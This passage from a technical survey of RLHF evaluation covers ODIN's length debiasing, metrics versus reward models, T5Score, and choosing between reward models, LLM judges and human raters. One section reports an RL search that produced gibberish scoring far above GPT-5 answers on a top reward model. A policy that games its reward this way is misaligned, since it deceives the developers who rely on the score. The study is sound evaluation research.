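*ODIN* (2024) proposed one remedy. It gives the reward model two outputs, $r^Q$ for quality and $r^L$ for length, and trains their sum to predict human choices. It adds the following term to the training loss:

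$$|\rho(r^Q, \ell)| - \rho(r^L, \ell)$$

where $\rho$ is the Pearson correlation within a batch of answers and $\ell$ is the answer's length. The term reaches its minimum of −1 when $r^L$ follows length perfectly and $r^Q$ has no correlation with it. The policy then trains only on $r^Q$. This almost eliminated the correlation between reward and length, and the resulting policies did better than those from an ordinary reward model when their answers were equally long. One drawback is that some long answers really are better, and $r^Q$ may no longer give them full credit.

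A reward model can give high scores to text that makes no sense, as well as to long or flattering answers that look reasonable. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to search for such nonsense, with the reward model's score as the only feedback. They attacked the Skywork model that led RewardBench 2. Reference answers from GPT-5 had an average reward of 17.48, while gibberish from two versions of the attack averaged 33.64 and 43.78. Nearly all the gibberish from one version, and all of it from the other, scored higher than the GPT-5 answer to the same prompt.

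Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 16 means about one person in ten million would prefer the GPT-5 answer. That probability is absurd because the reward model has learned nothing about text of this kind. Random text did not score highly, averaging −3.42. The high scores came from a deliberate search without a drift penalty, so they show what a policy could find under strong optimisation, not how a held-out reward model usually behaves.

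BARTScore might not expose this failure. The gibberish contained many repeated fragments, which tend to raise BARTScore. The mix of languages should lower it, but it is unclear which effect would be stronger.

BARTScore may be easier to exploit than a learned reward model. Ordinary minimum risk training made translation models collapse into repetition, without any deliberate search for weaknesses. However, the two experiments used different tasks and models, so they do not settle the question.

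### Are metrics and reward models the same thing?

Gehrmann (2025), in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, argues that metrics and reward models do the same job. Both give a generated text a score that should match human judgement. In Gehrmann's view, the key difference is that metrics tend to be more specialised, while reward models tend to assess broad abilities across many tasks. Papers in each field seldom cite work from the other, and Gehrmann thinks both fields repeat mistakes as a result.

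Evaluation metrics and reward models already overlap. BLEURT began as a translation metric, and researchers later tested it as a training reward. DPO represents rewards using a language model's own probabilities, which metric researchers had long used to measure quality. Versions of *MetaMetrics* have scored highly both in a translation-metric competition and on the original RewardBench.

Gehrmann adds two experiments. In the first, evaluators had to choose the better of two translations that human raters had scored similarly. CometKiwi, a metric from 2022 with 550 million parameters, competed with the two best language models on this test:

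| Direction | GPT-4o | Aya Expanse, 32 billion parameters | CometKiwi |
|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 71% | 62% | 59% |
| English to German | 61% | 69% | 68% |
| Chinese to English | 77% | 76% | 59% |
| English to Chinese | 80% | 79% | 86% |

CometKiwi beat GPT-4o in the two translation directions out of English but lost clearly in the other two. A small, specialised metric can therefore compete with a much larger judge, but not reliably.

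The other experiment compared ways of judging whether an article supports a summary, using 7,793 examples with human labels. A metric trained on similar labels had a correlation of 0.59 with the human labels, while the LLM judges' correlations ranged from 0.42 to 0.50. Gehrmann acknowledges that quirks in the labels may have helped the trained metric.

The judges also made similar mistakes. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 gave the same verdict on 89% of the summaries. The judges were right between 70% and 74% of the time, so two judges with unrelated errors would have agreed on about 60%. Errors in the human labels explain part of the difference, but a second LLM judge may still add less information than it appears to.

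Neither experiment supports BARTScore in particular. CometKiwi and the summary metric were both trained on human ratings, so they are closer to reward models than to BARTScore. The results suggest that a small model can do well if it was trained on human judgements of the right task, but BARTScore was not.

Despite the similarities, Gehrmann concludes from Goodhart's law that one cannot replace the other. On this view, even a reward model can be an independent check if nobody has optimised the policy against it or a closely related model.

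### T5Score, a metric between the two

Qin, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *T5Score*, kept BARTScore's formula but trained the underlying model on human rankings. The team includes all three authors of the BARTScore paper. They began with mT5, a multilingual language model, and trained it on paraphrases, much as for the ParaBank2 checkpoint. Then they used pairs of translations with human scores to minimise

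$$\max\big(0,\; f(\hat{y}^-) - f(\hat{y}^+) + \alpha(m^+ - m^-)\big)$$

Here $f$ is the average log-probability, $\hat{y}^+$ is the better translation, $\hat{y}^-$ is the worse one, and $m^+$ and $m^-$ are their human scores. The better translation's $f$ has to exceed the worse one's by a margin that grows with the difference in human scores. Suppose the required margin is 0.5, and the translations have average log-probabilities of −1.2 and −1.5. The lead is 0.3, so the loss is 0.2. Once the lead reaches 0.5, the loss is zero and training stops pushing the two apart. The Bradley–Terry loss instead keeps falling as the lead grows.

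The average correlation with human judgement on translations from a 2020 competition shows what each step contributed:

| Metric | Before training on human scores | After |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 0.316 | |
| T5Score, 0.58 billion parameters | 0.313 | 0.337 |
| T5Score, 1.2 billion parameters | 0.327 | 0.354 |
| T5Score, 3.7 billion parameters | 0.333 | 0.360 |
| COMET | | 0.354 |

Training on human scores improved the smallest model slightly more than making it six times larger did. Before that training, the smallest model was no better than BARTScore.

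On summaries, however, the version trained without human scores did better. Qin and colleagues had too few rated summaries for training, so the other version had learned only from ratings of translations. A reward model trained on one kind of request could likewise be less reliable when used on another.

T5Score would be more accurate than BARTScore on tasks with suitable human ratings. But if those ratings come from the policy's own preference data, T5Score loses BARTScore's main advantage as an alignment check, which is its independence from the reward model. It is also unknown whether ranking training stops the metric from giving repetitive text high scores. Pairs of ordinary translations contain little extreme repetition, so the model may never learn to score it low.

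### Choosing an evaluator

A held-out reward model is usually the best automatic check for a broad mix of requests, because it needs no references and can assess refusals. It should come from a different developer than the training reward model and use a different base model and different preference data. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that reward models trained on the same data can behave very differently on unfamiliar text. Even a reward model similar to the training one may therefore catch some failures, but it would be an unreliable check because Stiennon and colleagues' agreement rates suggest that the two models' errors would overlap.

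How much BARTScore adds depends on its accuracy for the task. Suppose the held-out reward model picks the better of two answers 70% of the time and the two scores make unrelated errors:

| BARTScore's accuracy | Chance that the reward model is right when they agree | When they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 74% | 66% |
| 65% | 81% | 56% |

At 55% accuracy, which is close to the results for long answers without references, BARTScore provides very weak evidence about any single pair. At 65%, which is plausible when a source or good reference largely determines the answer, a disagreement means the reward model's choice is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. BARTScore is therefore worth running on summaries, translations and rewrites.

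An LLM judge is the better choice when an answer needs reasoning to assess, or when the team wants a written explanation. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reproduces a standard prompt, which contains the user's question, two answers, and instructions to ignore the answers' order and length. Such instructions may not be enough, since Gehrmann cites studies in which more detailed prompts made little difference to judges' performance.

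Changing the procedure is safer than relying on the judge's prompt. *Contrastive Activation-Guided Zeroth-Order Preference Optimisation for Memory-Efficient LLM Alignment* (2026) compares answers to 500 HH-RLHF prompts twice, with the order reversed the second time. An answer wins only if the judge prefers it both times, and inconsistent verdicts count as ties. This controls for order but not for length, so the team still needs to compare answers of similar length. A judge from the same model family as either reward model may also share that reward model's errors.

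Human raters are necessary when automatic scores conflict or when the result will decide whether to release a model. They are most valuable on specialised subjects, where automatic judges can fail badly. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026), three LLM judges compared research hypotheses that scientists had rated, and sometimes agreed with the scientists less often than chance. Reward models trained on the scientists' ratings did better, but the weakest of five still reached only about 58.5% agreement. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) found that automatic scores matched the preferences of people with some expertise in a subject 65.0% of the time, but those of deeper experts only 57.3% of the time.

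The choice of raters can change the result. When Xu and colleagues analysed 50 written explanations from experts and 50 from crowdworkers, the experts mentioned factual accuracy 36 times and the crowdworkers 20 times. Crowdworkers more often based their choice on conciseness or specific detail. They may be adequate judges of clarity, but a team that suspects a loss of accuracy needs raters who know the subject. The experts took 15 to 30 minutes per question, and 260 judgements cost $845. At that price, a team can afford expert ratings for a few hundred answers.
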